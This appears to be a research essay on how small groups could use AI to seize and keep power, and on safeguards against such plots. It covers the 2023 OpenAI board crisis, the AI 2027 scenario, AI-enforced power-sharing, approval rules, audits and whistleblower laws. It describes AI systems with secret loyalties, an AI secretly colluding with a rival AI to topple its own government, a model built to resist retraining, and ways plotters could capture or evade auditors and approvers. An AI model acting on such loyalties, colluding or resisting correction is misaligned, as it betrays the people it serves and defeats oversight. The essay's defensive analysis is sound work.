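### Why the directors lost

The directors were a small group with full legal power, and they lost to Altman, who had the support of Microsoft, other investors and almost the entire staff. His return was therefore not a victory for one person over a group. He needed the directors' agreement to be reinstated, and they gave it because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

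The staff's threat to leave probably decided the contest. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, but if only Altman and Brockman had left for Microsoft, OpenAI would have kept most of its staff. The letter does not show why people signed. Some admired Altman, and many had shares to sell. Others may have signed because the directors had explained so little, or because everyone else was signing. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

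Nobody knows how many signatories would have left, since signing a letter is easier than changing jobs. But even if only half had left, OpenAI would have lost about 370 people within days, probably including many of its best researchers.

The threat to leave depended on how many employees made it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that her team was particularly concerned about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI. She left after learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve the team, according to The Mendocino Voice, but her departure did not save it.

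In 2023 the employees used their power to bring a leader back. They might also use it against a chief executive who was trying to seize a government, but what they did in 2023 is weak evidence that they would. Many of them would have to believe the accusation and act on it even if they lost the value of their shares.

### If the researchers were mostly AI systems

In 2017, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed in an email, writing that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual". The threat to leave still worked in 2023, at least when nearly all the staff made it together. Automated research could prove Brockman and Sutskever right, because the AI systems doing the research would stay on the company's computers even if the staff left.

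How much a walkout would hurt the company depends on how AI and people work together. Suppose AI does 90% of the research and people do the other 10%. If the two work separately, losing 97% of the staff, the share who signed the letter in 2023, would reduce output by only about 10%. But if every project needs a human decision, the same walkout could stop nearly all the research until the company found replacements.

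The company might then depend on far fewer people. Twenty indispensable researchers could agree on a threat more easily than 745 employees, but a chief executive could also buy them off more easily. Paying each person $50 million would cost $1 billion for the twenty and about $37 billion for the 745.

The companies' own figures suggest this point is getting closer but has not arrived. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the 26% figure is based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

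OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

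There is less independent evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

If Anthropic's figure of 26% applied to a whole company, and AI could do that share alone but none of the rest, a walkout by 97% of the staff would stop about 72% of the work. The loss could be larger, because the 26% needs supervision, or smaller, because the remaining staff could give more of the work to AI. Either way, employees who left together could still do great damage. OpenAI has grown to about 4,500 people, so automation has not yet made its workforce small. It may be harder, though, to get 4,500 people to act together than 770.

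Automation could help either the board or the chief executive, depending on whom the AI systems obey. Suppose AI systems had done nearly all of OpenAI's research in November 2023 and had taken instructions from whomever the board appointed. The four directors might then have ignored the letter and won. If the systems had obeyed Altman personally, he might have won without the letter. The executive in the AI Futures Project scenario is in this second position, since his AI already does most of the research when he gives the order.

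Microsoft's influence might last longer than the employees'. An automated laboratory needs more computing power than one staffed by people, so whoever owns the data centres could still threaten to withhold it. A chief executive would then have fewer people to satisfy, but they would run large companies and be much harder to replace than most researchers.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

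OpenAI's for-profit company is now a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, governs it, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The foundation owns a little over a fifth of the company, about as much as Microsoft, but it can appoint and remove the company's directors. A small group therefore still has the legal power to dismiss Altman, who rejoined the board in 2024. Most of its members joined after an earlier board had dismissed him and he had returned, which showed that a dismissal might not last. Campbell testified that she worried the directors who joined after his return had less AI safety experience than those they replaced.

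Meta, which also develops advanced AI, gives its board much less power. Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and he holds a majority of shareholder votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If directors dismissed him, he could replace them and return. Under Meta's own rules, nobody can remove him for long without his consent, which is close to the position Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk would have at OpenAI. Apart from courts and regulators, the people best able to restrain him are those whose work or equipment Meta cannot do without.

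## The Oversight Committee in AI 2027: several people in control of one superintelligence

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues, has two endings. In the more hopeful one, a committee controls a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans in every field. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive in 2023, but they could not run the company without its staff. The committee would not depend on employees in this way, because its AI systems do all the work. Kastner later set his story about a chief executive at OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*.

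### From oversight to control

In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's latest model may be working against the company. The White House, which already fears that OpenBrain has become too powerful, expands the company's government contract to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after employees protest. The committee then votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have been tied.

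In November, the President uses emergency industrial powers to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The heads of the other companies go along partly because they get a place in the new leadership. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

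Some members fantasise about taking over the world, though they would not describe it that way even to themselves. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine how these people might reason. An executive thinks he has to act before the President orders the AI systems to obey him personally. The President thinks it is crazy for an unelected executive to hold so much power. Each sees his own plan as self-defence, so rivalry inside a group could give its members a new motive for a coup.

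Nobody acts on these thoughts. Some members have scruples, while others fear that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AI systems would betray them. A secret loyalty in the AI would also be hard to hide, because OpenBrain has switched to a model that reasons in plain English, and researchers read that reasoning. Those who still want more power decide to wait, and the committee writes rules for sharing power.

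The most important rules concern the Spec, a document that sets out the goals and principles the AI systems should follow. Changing it requires the full committee's approval, and under the Spec the systems should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AI. The committee's formally approved orders outrank those of individual project leaders, whose orders outrank everyone else's. Every member can also read the logs of every other member's conversations with the models, so no member can secretly ask a superintelligence for help removing another.

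The members support different candidates in the 2028 presidential election, but because of these logs, none can get campaign advice from the AI without the others finding out. They agree to give both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might otherwise go to the press. The election is still not completely fair, because the model that OpenBrain releases to the public has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. This probably helps the Vice President, who wins easily.

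The committee gains its power through government action, so it would be a cabal only if its members agreed to keep that power illegally. *AI 2027* treats its position as unstable. People would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand that democratic institutions take over. The members would then have to give up control or subvert democracy, perhaps after purging some of their colleagues. If they subverted democracy, they could probably stay in power indefinitely. This is one reason Kokotajlo and his colleagues present the ending as a forecast rather than a recommendation. They also say it turns out well partly through luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

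One reader of Kastner's scenario asked the AI Futures Project for a version in which a small group like this committee has a power struggle. The original scenario says the main struggle would most likely have taken place in 2028 but does not describe it.

### What loyalty to a group requires

An AI system that serves one person can follow that person's latest instruction, but one that serves a committee needs rules for when the members disagree or the membership changes, and each rule favours somebody.

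| Event | Possible rule | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Two project leaders give opposite orders | The AI does nothing until the committee votes | Whoever prefers things as they are |
| The committee is deadlocked | The President decides | The President |
| A member dies | The seat stays empty | The surviving members |
| A member dies | A successor named in advance takes the seat | The dead member's allies |
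| Somebody proposes a new voting rule | Everyone must agree | Anyone who gains from the old rule |

Requiring unanimity to change the Spec gives whoever drafts the first version a lasting advantage. If each of 20 committee members has an independent 90% chance of approving a change, it will pass only 12% of the time. A single member whom the first draft favours can also block any correction.

*AI 2027* does not say how the committee could expel a member. If a simple majority could do it, the unanimity rule would offer little protection. Eleven of the 20 could expel the other nine, six of the eleven could then expel five, and the committee could keep shrinking to four, three and then two members, who could rewrite the Spec as they liked. Members who foresaw this might refuse to begin the expulsions, for the same reasons that some coalitions hold together without binding promises. If expulsion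 instead required the consent of the member being expelled, the committee could never remove a traitor.

The AI would also need a standard for what counts as consent. If the President's guards locked the other members in a room until they all signed a new Spec, every signature would be genuine, and a system that checked only signatures would accept the change. To reject it, a system would have to judge whether the members had signed freely, which would give it some power over the committee. The members would have to decide how much of that power it should have.

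### A promise that outlasts the person who made it

People who share power cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises to each other. An executive may sincerely promise a general half the power, but ten years later the general may be old, robots may have replaced most of his troops, and the executive may have a son who wants the general's job. Courts can enforce ordinary business contracts, but they could not enforce this agreement because both people have put themselves above the law.

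In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could fill this gap. They assume that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Such systems could store a detailed statement of somebody's goals, or even an artificial mind that understood those goals and could apply them to new situations. Error correction would keep the copies accurate, and storing them in many places would protect them from accidents.

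The institution also has to keep the AI systems that carry out the goals from gradually changing those goals. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the AI in its original state, tell it what had happened since, and ask what to do. It could also consult many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each of eleven copies had an independent 5% chance of having drifted from the original goals, the chance that at least six had drifted would be about six in a million. Voting helps much less if the copies drift together, and not at all if the same new situation misleads all of them.

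If the institution also had unrivalled economic and military power, Finnveden and colleagues think it could watch potential opponents closely enough to stop them, and then pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim that this is feasible but leave open whether anyone would do it. Their strongest claim also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up. A cabal in one country could not count on that agreement, but the executive and the general would be satisfied with control that lasted thirty years.

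In the fictional scenario of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1, which is built to put enforcing a treaty first, even if someone later orders it not to or tries to retrain it. The two countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only this AI, and they do so at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the chips, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat its own AI systems. Three people who had taken over a state could use the same method to protect an agreement to share power.

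### How an enforced agreement could fail

The enforcer has to be strong before any partner is strong enough to ignore it. In the earlier example, Anna, Boris and Clara have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. An AI that sided with anyone under attack would need more than 6 units to protect Anna from Boris and Clara. If Clara's power grew to 8, it would need more than 9. Clara's partners would want the AI in place early, but she controls the AI systems that could build it. Her control of those systems is a version of what Forethought calls exclusive access, and it gives her a chance to delay until she no longer needs an agreement.

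A secret loyalty would be worse than a delay, because the partners may give up their own defences once they trust the enforcer. This happens to China's leaders in *AI 2027*. They think the treaty protects them, but their own AI has secretly agreed to let its American counterpart replace their government in return for a larger share of the resources in space. In 2030 the Chinese AI sabotages their attempts to suppress protests, and they lose power in a bloodless coup.

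Even so, a partner might accept an enforcer that he could not fully check. Suppose he thinks he has a 50% chance of being purged without an enforcer, and would get the same share of power either way. If an honest enforcer would protect him completely and a dishonest one would ruin him, he should accept it unless he thinks it is probably dishonest. He could improve his odds by insisting on helping to design it, as both countries' AI systems do with Consensus-1, but only if he has experts or an AI of his own that he can trust.

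Partners may also disagree about what they agreed to. Three conspirators might promise to "share control of the army equally" and disagree five years later about whether that covers the satellites and software that now do most of the army's work. Finnveden and colleagues' method of consulting an AI in its original state would help if the three had originally meant the same thing, but not much if each had understood the words differently or if they had left them vague because they could not agree. The AI would then have to pick an interpretation, and any partner it decided against might suspect another of having influenced it.

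Kokotajlo and Lifland list future decisions that no present agreement could cover in detail, such as who owns resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a very cautious institution could avoid situations that its original values did not settle, in the extreme case by halting technological and social progress. A ruling group might therefore hold back a country's progress to avoid questions that its own agreement does not settle.

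### Easier to form and harder to end

A cabal would be easier to form if its members trusted an enforcer to guarantee their shares of power. Anna and Boris would then have much less reason to stay out of a coup for fear of Clara. A lone plotter would get no comparable benefit, because he has nobody to share power with.

The agreement would not protect the plotters before the coup. A recruit could still report them, and Machiavelli's advice to put nothing in writing applies especially to a power-sharing agreement trained into an AI, because an auditor who found it could learn who was in the plot and what each member expected to receive. The plotters could wait until after the coup to install it, but then Anna and Boris would again be relying on Clara's word.

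After a successful coup, the same agreement could keep the group in power longer. Juntas have often ended because the officers quarrelled or decided to hand over to civilians. An enforcer could stop quarrels from becoming fights and stop some of the members from giving up power. If ten rulers each had an independent 80% chance of wanting to restore elections, a majority would want to about 97% of the time, but all ten would agree only about 11% of the time. A member who feared prison under an elected government would have good reason to insist that the agreement require unanimity.

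The partners might still leave themselves a way to change the arrangement. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, and that few humans may want to create one they could never change. They also think some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive. An AI that refused to change its successors' loyalties without lawful approval could protect a constitution much as it could protect a cabal.

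### One secure ruler or several armed rivals

Whether a group is more dangerous than a single ruler also depends on what they would do with power. In a 2026 debate on LessWrong, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd argued that one person controlling an obedient superintelligence may be less dangerous than many people each controlling a powerful AI. His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, worried more about putting an elite in charge.

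Herd's first reason is that rivals with their own AI systems would be tempted to attack one another. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he compares their position to a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. Repeating the game can encourage cooperation because players can punish a betrayal later, but Herd thinks the first rival to attack would probably win, so there might be no later round. The danger grows with the number of rivals. If each had an independent 5% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10% with two rivals and 40% with ten.

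Herd's second reason is that security may make a ruler behave better. Past rulers feared overthrow, needed their subjects' labour and listened to advisers who flattered them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Since Herd thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, he expects such a ruler would probably treat people well and become a better person over time. He guesses that the chance of a good outcome is between 90% and 99%, but stresses that he is very uncertain.

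In the debate, cousin_it replied that defences also improve as technology develops, so an individual with a powerful AI may never be able to threaten everyone. Herd answered that defence would have to work against every kind of weapon, since one failure could be enough. Neither could show how the balance between attack and defence will change. This matters a great deal to the comparison, because having several rivals is much less dangerous than Herd fears if defence usually wins.

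A commenter challenged the claim about security, arguing that people often improve morally because something in their lives is wrong, and that a ruler who could have any comfort might never make the effort. The commenter compared him to a three-year-old whose every wish is granted by an AI, and who would be unlikely to grow into a good adult. The AI could also lead the ruler towards a religion or an ideology as easily as towards concern for everyone's welfare. Another reader observed that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a secure ruler might reshape culture to make people admire him. Herd accepted that this was a concern.

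Selection also makes a malevolent ruler more likely. Herd thinks that truly malevolent people make up less than 1% of humanity but are overrepresented in positions of power. Someone who seizes a state is even less typical of humanity than other powerful people. An unusually secure and contented ruler may be kinder than he would have been under threat, but that offers little reassurance if he was cruel to begin with.

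Herd's argument gives a reason to prefer a single ruler to rivals with separate AI systems, but not to a committee that shares one system. He thinks a small group whose members cooperated would probably be safer than one person, because the others could moderate the wishes of an exceptionally bad member. He would rather people avoided both arrangements, either by not building superintelligence or by giving it good values of its own.

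### Would better advisers make a dictator govern better?

Existing dictatorships offer some evidence about rule by one person, though none of their rulers has been as secure as the one Herd imagines. *The Personalist Penalty*, a 2025 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research by Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu, found slower economic growth under personal dictators than under autocracies with stronger institutions. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 3%, the slower one will be about 25% smaller after 30 years. It is hard to be sure how much of the gap personal rule causes, since economic trouble may also make it easier for one person to take control.

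A model by Egorov and Sonin that predates the ones described above may explain some of the bad government. In it, a dictator chooses his chief adviser. A competent adviser is better at judging whether a plot against the dictator would succeed, so he is more likely to betray the dictator at the right moment. A dictator who feels vulnerable may therefore prefer someone mediocre but loyal.

An AI adviser could be both competent and loyal, so the dictator would not have to choose between the two. This could prevent disasters that happen because officials are incompetent or afraid to report bad news. But the dictator would have to be confident that the adviser was not secretly loyal to anyone else, and he would have to listen to it. Better advice would also help him get whatever he wanted, even if that was to move the country's wealth to his family.

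Good advice from an AI would not make the ruler's promises credible either. People hesitate to build factories if he can take them whenever he likes. An AI might tell him that seizing factories is bad for growth, but he could still seize them unless he gave the AI the power to refuse his orders. In a highly automated economy he might not need private investors, since his own AI systems could plan and build the factories. Growth might then be just as fast under one ruler as under many, but it would be a worse measure of how well other people lived, because the ruler would no longer need their work and would have less reason to share the proceeds.

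### What a second or a tenth ruler would add

A larger group is more likely to include somebody who cares about the people outside it. If each member independently has a 20% chance of wanting to return power to the public, a group of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one person who wants to. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody dangerous. If 1% of potential rulers are sadists, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one.

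The risk depends on how much each member can do alone. Requiring unanimous approval for every decision would stop the sadist from using the AI systems to hurt people without the others' consent, but it would also stop the member who wants to restore democracy from handing over control. That member might still be able to tell outsiders what the group is planning.

In *AI 2027*, a committee member who learned of a plot against democracy could go to Congress or the press. Congress could do little if all the country's AI systems opposed it, but a divided committee could not use them all for one side. Some members might then give up power rather than defend the plot in public. Control could pass to Congress, a larger group that would probably include more people who cared about outsiders, and it might spread from there to the public.

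The other members could try to prevent this by purging the dissenter, outvoting him or offering him a larger share of power. Some might fear that a more open government would uncover crimes they had committed while gaining power. The superintelligence might also offer them a plan so unlikely to fail, and involving so little violence, that the dissenter would struggle to persuade anyone to resist.

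The figure of 89% is probably too high for a real committee, because its members would not be independent. Those in *AI 2027* come from a few technology companies and one administration, and most are there because they sought power. Ten such similar people may represent hardly more values than one person. They could also trade favours, each accepting the others' pet projects in return for his own, and the public would then have to live with all ten members' projects. Vetoes protect only the people who hold them, as they did in Chile.

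A group that shares one AI system seems less dangerous to the public than one secure ruler, as long as its members cannot easily expel each other. The worst member needs the others' consent, and one of them might go public. This advantage would shrink if each member had a separate AI, because they might then become the armed rivals Herd fears. It would also shrink if an enforced agreement punished dissent. The shared logs in *AI 2027* stop members from secretly asking the superintelligence how to betray one another, but they would also expose a dissenter who asked it how to warn Congress.

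## Approval rules, auditors and leniency: safeguards against one plotter and against several

The committee's rules in *AI 2027* mostly protect its members from one another, whereas Forethought proposes safeguards that would protect the public. Many of these safeguards increase the number of people needed to seize control, so they can hinder a lone plotter much more than a group. A rule that forces a lone plotter to find a partner may stop him altogether, but a group of three may already include the partner it needs.

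The table shows how six of the proposals would affect each kind of plot.

| Safeguard | Against one person | Against a cabal |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed command of military AI | Strong | Weak if a few commanders together control enough force |
| Approval by several people | Strong if he can neither choose nor deceive the approvers | None if the approvers belong to the cabal |
| AI that refuses unlawful help | Strong while he cannot change the AI | The same, but a cabal is more likely to include someone who can change it |
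| Audits for secret loyalties | As good as the audits | Weaker if a member runs the tests |
| Access shared among institutions | Strong | Weaker if members come from several of the institutions |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Strong against the head of one supplier, weak against a head of state | Weak if it includes the heads of several suppliers |

### Dividing command of an automated army

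Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. A general plotting a coup would then face reluctant officers, as Yoon did in Seoul. Alternatively, a large force could act together but require several people to approve its orders, perhaps with a court that can veto unlawful ones.

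A rule against control by one person does not limit what two people can do together. For example, an army might divide 1,000 armed robots equally among five commanders, when 300 are enough to seize the capital. Each commander has only 200, so the army follows the rule, but any two commanders could stage a coup. If the army wants a plot to need at least five commanders, any four must have fewer than 300 robots between them. With equal shares, each must then have fewer than 75, which takes at least 14 commanders. If Davidson is right that a tenth of the force might be enough while the rest does nothing, the army would need more than 40 commanders.

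Forethought suggests more tentatively that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. Such a ban would restrict a small group as much as a single leader. But robots in Seoul could have carried 40 lawmakers out of the chamber without firing a shot, so the ban would have to cover other kinds of force too.

Another proposal is an off-switch that works even if the AI has a secret loyalty. However, a plotter could use it to disable the machines defending the government. If ten officials each had a switch, and each had an independent 5% chance of being willing to misuse it, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was willing. If all ten had to agree, one plotter among them could keep his robots running by refusing. Requiring any three of the ten avoids both problems fairly well. The chance that three or more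 are willing to misuse the switch is about 1.2%, and plotters would need eight of the ten officials to prevent its use.

### What a second signature is worth

Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action. Forethought suggests it for military orders and for access to AI models that lack safeguards, among other things. How much protection it gives depends on who chooses the second person.

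Suppose each official has a 5% chance of being corruptible, independently of the others. If a leader needs the signature of one particular colleague, the chance that both are corruptible is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If he can choose among ten colleagues and finds a willing one whenever one exists, the chance is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 2%. With 50 colleagues to choose from, it is 4.6%, close to the 5% chance with no approval rule. A company that authorises more people to approve requests, so that somebody is always available, may therefore weaken this safeguard.

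The next table adds some variations, also with invented numbers.

| Approval rule | Chance of abuse |
|---|---|
| The leader acts alone | 5% |
| One fixed co-signer | 0.25% |
| The leader chooses among ten co-signers | 2.0% |
| The same, but each person who refuses has a 50% chance of reporting him | 0.48% |
| One fixed co-signer, a close friend who is 50% likely to be willing if the leader is | 2.5% |
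| One fixed co-signer, whom the leader has a 20% chance of deceiving if he is honest | 1.2% |

Someone other than the leader should therefore assign the approver. A refusal should be final, because a leader who can resubmit a request until he gets a willing approver has in effect chosen one. If the leader can choose the approver, a duty to report improper requests removes most of the advantage of choosing.

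The approver should work for a different employer, so that the leader doesn't control the approver's pay or promotion and is less likely to be his friend. Otherwise the leader may in effect control the second signature, as Pinochet controlled the army's veto in Chile. The approver also needs his own sources of information, because deception is a bigger danger than corruption in the table, and Kastner's executive gets his access by misleading people.

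Rotating the approvers helps most when a plot needs several approvals. If it needs three and the same person handles every request, one corrupt approver could sign them all, so the chance of abuse stays at 0.25%. With a different approver each time, it falls to 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. But if the plot needs only one approval, the leader can wait until a friend is on duty. Keeping the rota secret until he makes the request would prevent this.

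None of this stops a cabal that already includes the leader and the approver. The 0.25% figure is the chance that the people in these two jobs both happen to be corruptible, so it no longer applies if the plotters arranged for one of them to get the job. Requiring a third or fourth signature forces the cabal to be larger, but a cabal that controls the appointment of approvers could still fill every position with its own members.

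### AI that refuses, and who interprets its rules

An AI system trained to refuse to help with a coup should refuse ten people as firmly as one. Forethought wants developers to write this rule into their model specs, documents like the Spec in *AI 2027*. Systems that do AI research should also refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around the company's security.

Telling a system to obey the law is not enough, because inserting a secret loyalty may be legal. Many steps towards a coup also look like ordinary work. An engineer has to find a weakness in military software before repairing it, just as a hacker has to find it before exploiting it, and researchers who study secret loyalties may have to create some. Forethought suggests that AI systems could help with such research but keep records for people to check against each user's duties. Alternatively, the systems could require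 several people's approval, but then the choice of approvers matters again.

Somebody also has to decide what the rules mean in unclear cases, and Forethought sees dangers in each of the three options. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writer could have intentions that no other reader would guess. If they defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup by announcing a convenient interpretation. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but AI systems trained to defer to the court would obey. If AI systems judge for themselves, they might accept an unforeseen technical loophole.

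Replacing a single author with a committee protects against one usurper but gives several people an opportunity to seize control together. Forethought thinks it more promising to have the AI predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but admits that this is harder to define. It most firmly advises testing the rules on as many unusual cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

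### Audits, shared access and rival suppliers

An audit that can detect a secret loyalty should work whether the AI serves one person or five. Forethought wants auditors to have access to a model's inner workings, training data and training code so they can detect such loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that outside audits without such access rarely detected a secret loyalty.

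Developers can also make a loyalty harder to insert. For example, they can take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from the numbers that determine its behaviour. Any change to those numbers changes the code. If the company, an auditor and a government agency each keep a copy, an executive who later tampers with the model would have to alter all three records to hide the change. But fingerprinting does not help if he inserted the loyalty during training, before anyone took the fingerprint.

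Forethought suggests protecting the training by dividing it among separate teams. No single team leader could then control the whole process, although the leaders of all the teams could still do so together. A chief executive might not need their cooperation if he can replace them with people who obey him.

Sharing access to the most capable AI would weaken any plot that depends on having better systems than everyone else. Forethought proposes sharing strategic advice from AI widely and restricting military capabilities, with several government bodies supervising them. For capabilities that are not public, it wants auditors, employees, legislators from several parties and other trusted people to have the same level of access as company executives and the head of state. Giving them accounts is not enough, because a legislative committee that can run only a hundred copies of a system gets far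 less help from it than an executive who can run a million.

Stix and colleagues propose limiting access inside AI companies to what each person needs, with two internal bodies to supervise it. This could stop an ordinary employee from misusing a powerful system. It works against a cabal of executives only if the supervisors are independent of them, because executives are the most likely to have the highest level of access.

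Forethought also wants armed forces to buy from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could enable a coup by subverting its systems. The suppliers would need to use AI from different developers, because one developer could otherwise compromise them all. If a tenth of the force is enough for a coup, even five equal suppliers are too few, since each provides a fifth. The rule works much better if the other suppliers' machines actively resist the coup. It does little against a head of state whose orders all the machines follow.

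### Immunity for the first to confess

Offering immunity to the first plotter who confesses works only against groups, because it relies on giving each member a reason to distrust the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a plotter gains 30 if the coup succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, and that the coup has a 60% chance of success if nobody talks. Staying silent then has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = 6. If he thinks there is a probability *q* that another member will confess and ruin the plot, that value falls to 6 − 36*q*.

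If confessing earns him a reduced sentence, which he counts as a loss of 15, he should confess only if *q* is above 58%. With full immunity, he should confess if *q* is above 17%. When each of the other members has an independent 5% chance of confessing, *q* is 14% in a group of four and 19% in a group of five. On these numbers, the immunity offer would break up the group of five but not the group of four.

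The best evidence that such offers work comes from cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree not to compete. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began to guarantee immunity to the first qualifying firm that reported a cartel before an investigation had started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that leniency had made the authorities 62% more likely to detect a cartel and had reduced the rate at which firms formed them by 59%. He inferred these figures from changes in the number of cartels discovered, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

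Immunity may work less well against coups than against cartels. A cartel can last for years, which gives its members many chances to confess, but an offer of immunity is worthless once coup plotters have won and control the prosecutors. In Brazil, Bolsonaro's former aide Mauro Cid made a plea agreement and received two years in prison, far less than the other defendants. His evidence helped convict them, but he gave it after the plot had failed.

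In a self-coup, the prosecutors may answer to the main plotter from the start. A president's accomplices would have little reason to trust an offer of immunity that he could cancel, so the offer would have to come from an institution he doesn't control.

The American cartel policy denies leniency to the firm that led or started the cartel. This seems fair, but applying the same rule to coups may make recruits trust a plot's leader more, because they know he is unlikely to betray them if he cannot get immunity.

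### Protecting people who notice

Unlike immunity, which is for plotters, whistleblower protection also covers people who have done nothing wrong. It could help someone who unwittingly assisted a plot and later realizes it, so it can be useful against a single leader as long as he depends on human staff. It may be more useful against a cabal, because the members have to communicate and any of them can make a mistake that somebody notices.

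California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against employees whose jobs include assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. The law might not protect a data-centre engineer who noticed an unexplained training run, although general employment law could.

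The company must share these reports with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This protects an employee who suspects only the chief executive. But if the chief executive is working with the head of alignment and the employee does not know it, the head of alignment may still see her report. She could avoid this by reporting to the state attorney general, which the law also protects.

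Illinois has passed a similar law. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law's ban on retaliation and its requirement for anonymous reporting channels take effect in January 2028. Since August 2026, European Union law has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act.

Immunity and whistleblower protection don't help against a lone leader whose only helpers are AI systems, because he has no accomplice who could confess and no employee who could report him. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. This could expose a lone leader, but only if he could not switch off the alerts or use a version of the model without them, and Kastner's executive has such a version before his plot begins.

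### Who appoints the checkers in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The one-page accord is not legally enforceable. It calls on each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee all this.

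The table compares the accord with the Illinois law and with the companies' pledges to admit outside evaluators.

| Check | Who appoints the checkers | How a group at the top could capture them |
|---|---|---|
| The accord's auditors | The company | Choose a lenient firm or give it a narrow task |
| The accord's board committees | The company | Fill the committee with allies |
| Illinois's annual audits, from 2028 | The company | Choose a lenient firm, although state officials see its report |
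| Embedded evaluators | Probably the company, since the pledges are voluntary | Choose friendly evaluators or withdraw their access |

The accord does not create a common government auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it also does not define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then audit them. The gap Desai describes is real, though she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards.

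An honest auditor with a narrow task could be as useful to plotters as a dishonest one. The accord asks companies to monitor their models for risks such as hacking and chemical threats. An auditor could test for all of these risks and never check whether the model is secretly loyal to the chief executive.

How easily someone could capture a board committee depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg could capture the committee on his own. At OpenAI, plotters would need the support of the foundation or enough allies on the board.

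Illinois's law gives outsiders more information about companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, these companies must say how they prevent both insiders and outsiders from making unauthorised changes to unreleased models. This comes close to a safeguard against secret loyalties, but if the chief executive can authorise any change, his tampering might not count as unauthorised.

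The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, but the full reports will go to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. A cabal inside a company would therefore have to deceive or recruit people who work elsewhere. State officials might also be better placed than federal ones to resist a plot that involved the White House.

Companies must also report when a model deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. This rule might not cover a model that deceives the company's staff on the chief executive's orders. He could claim that he speaks for the developer, so the developer was not deceived.

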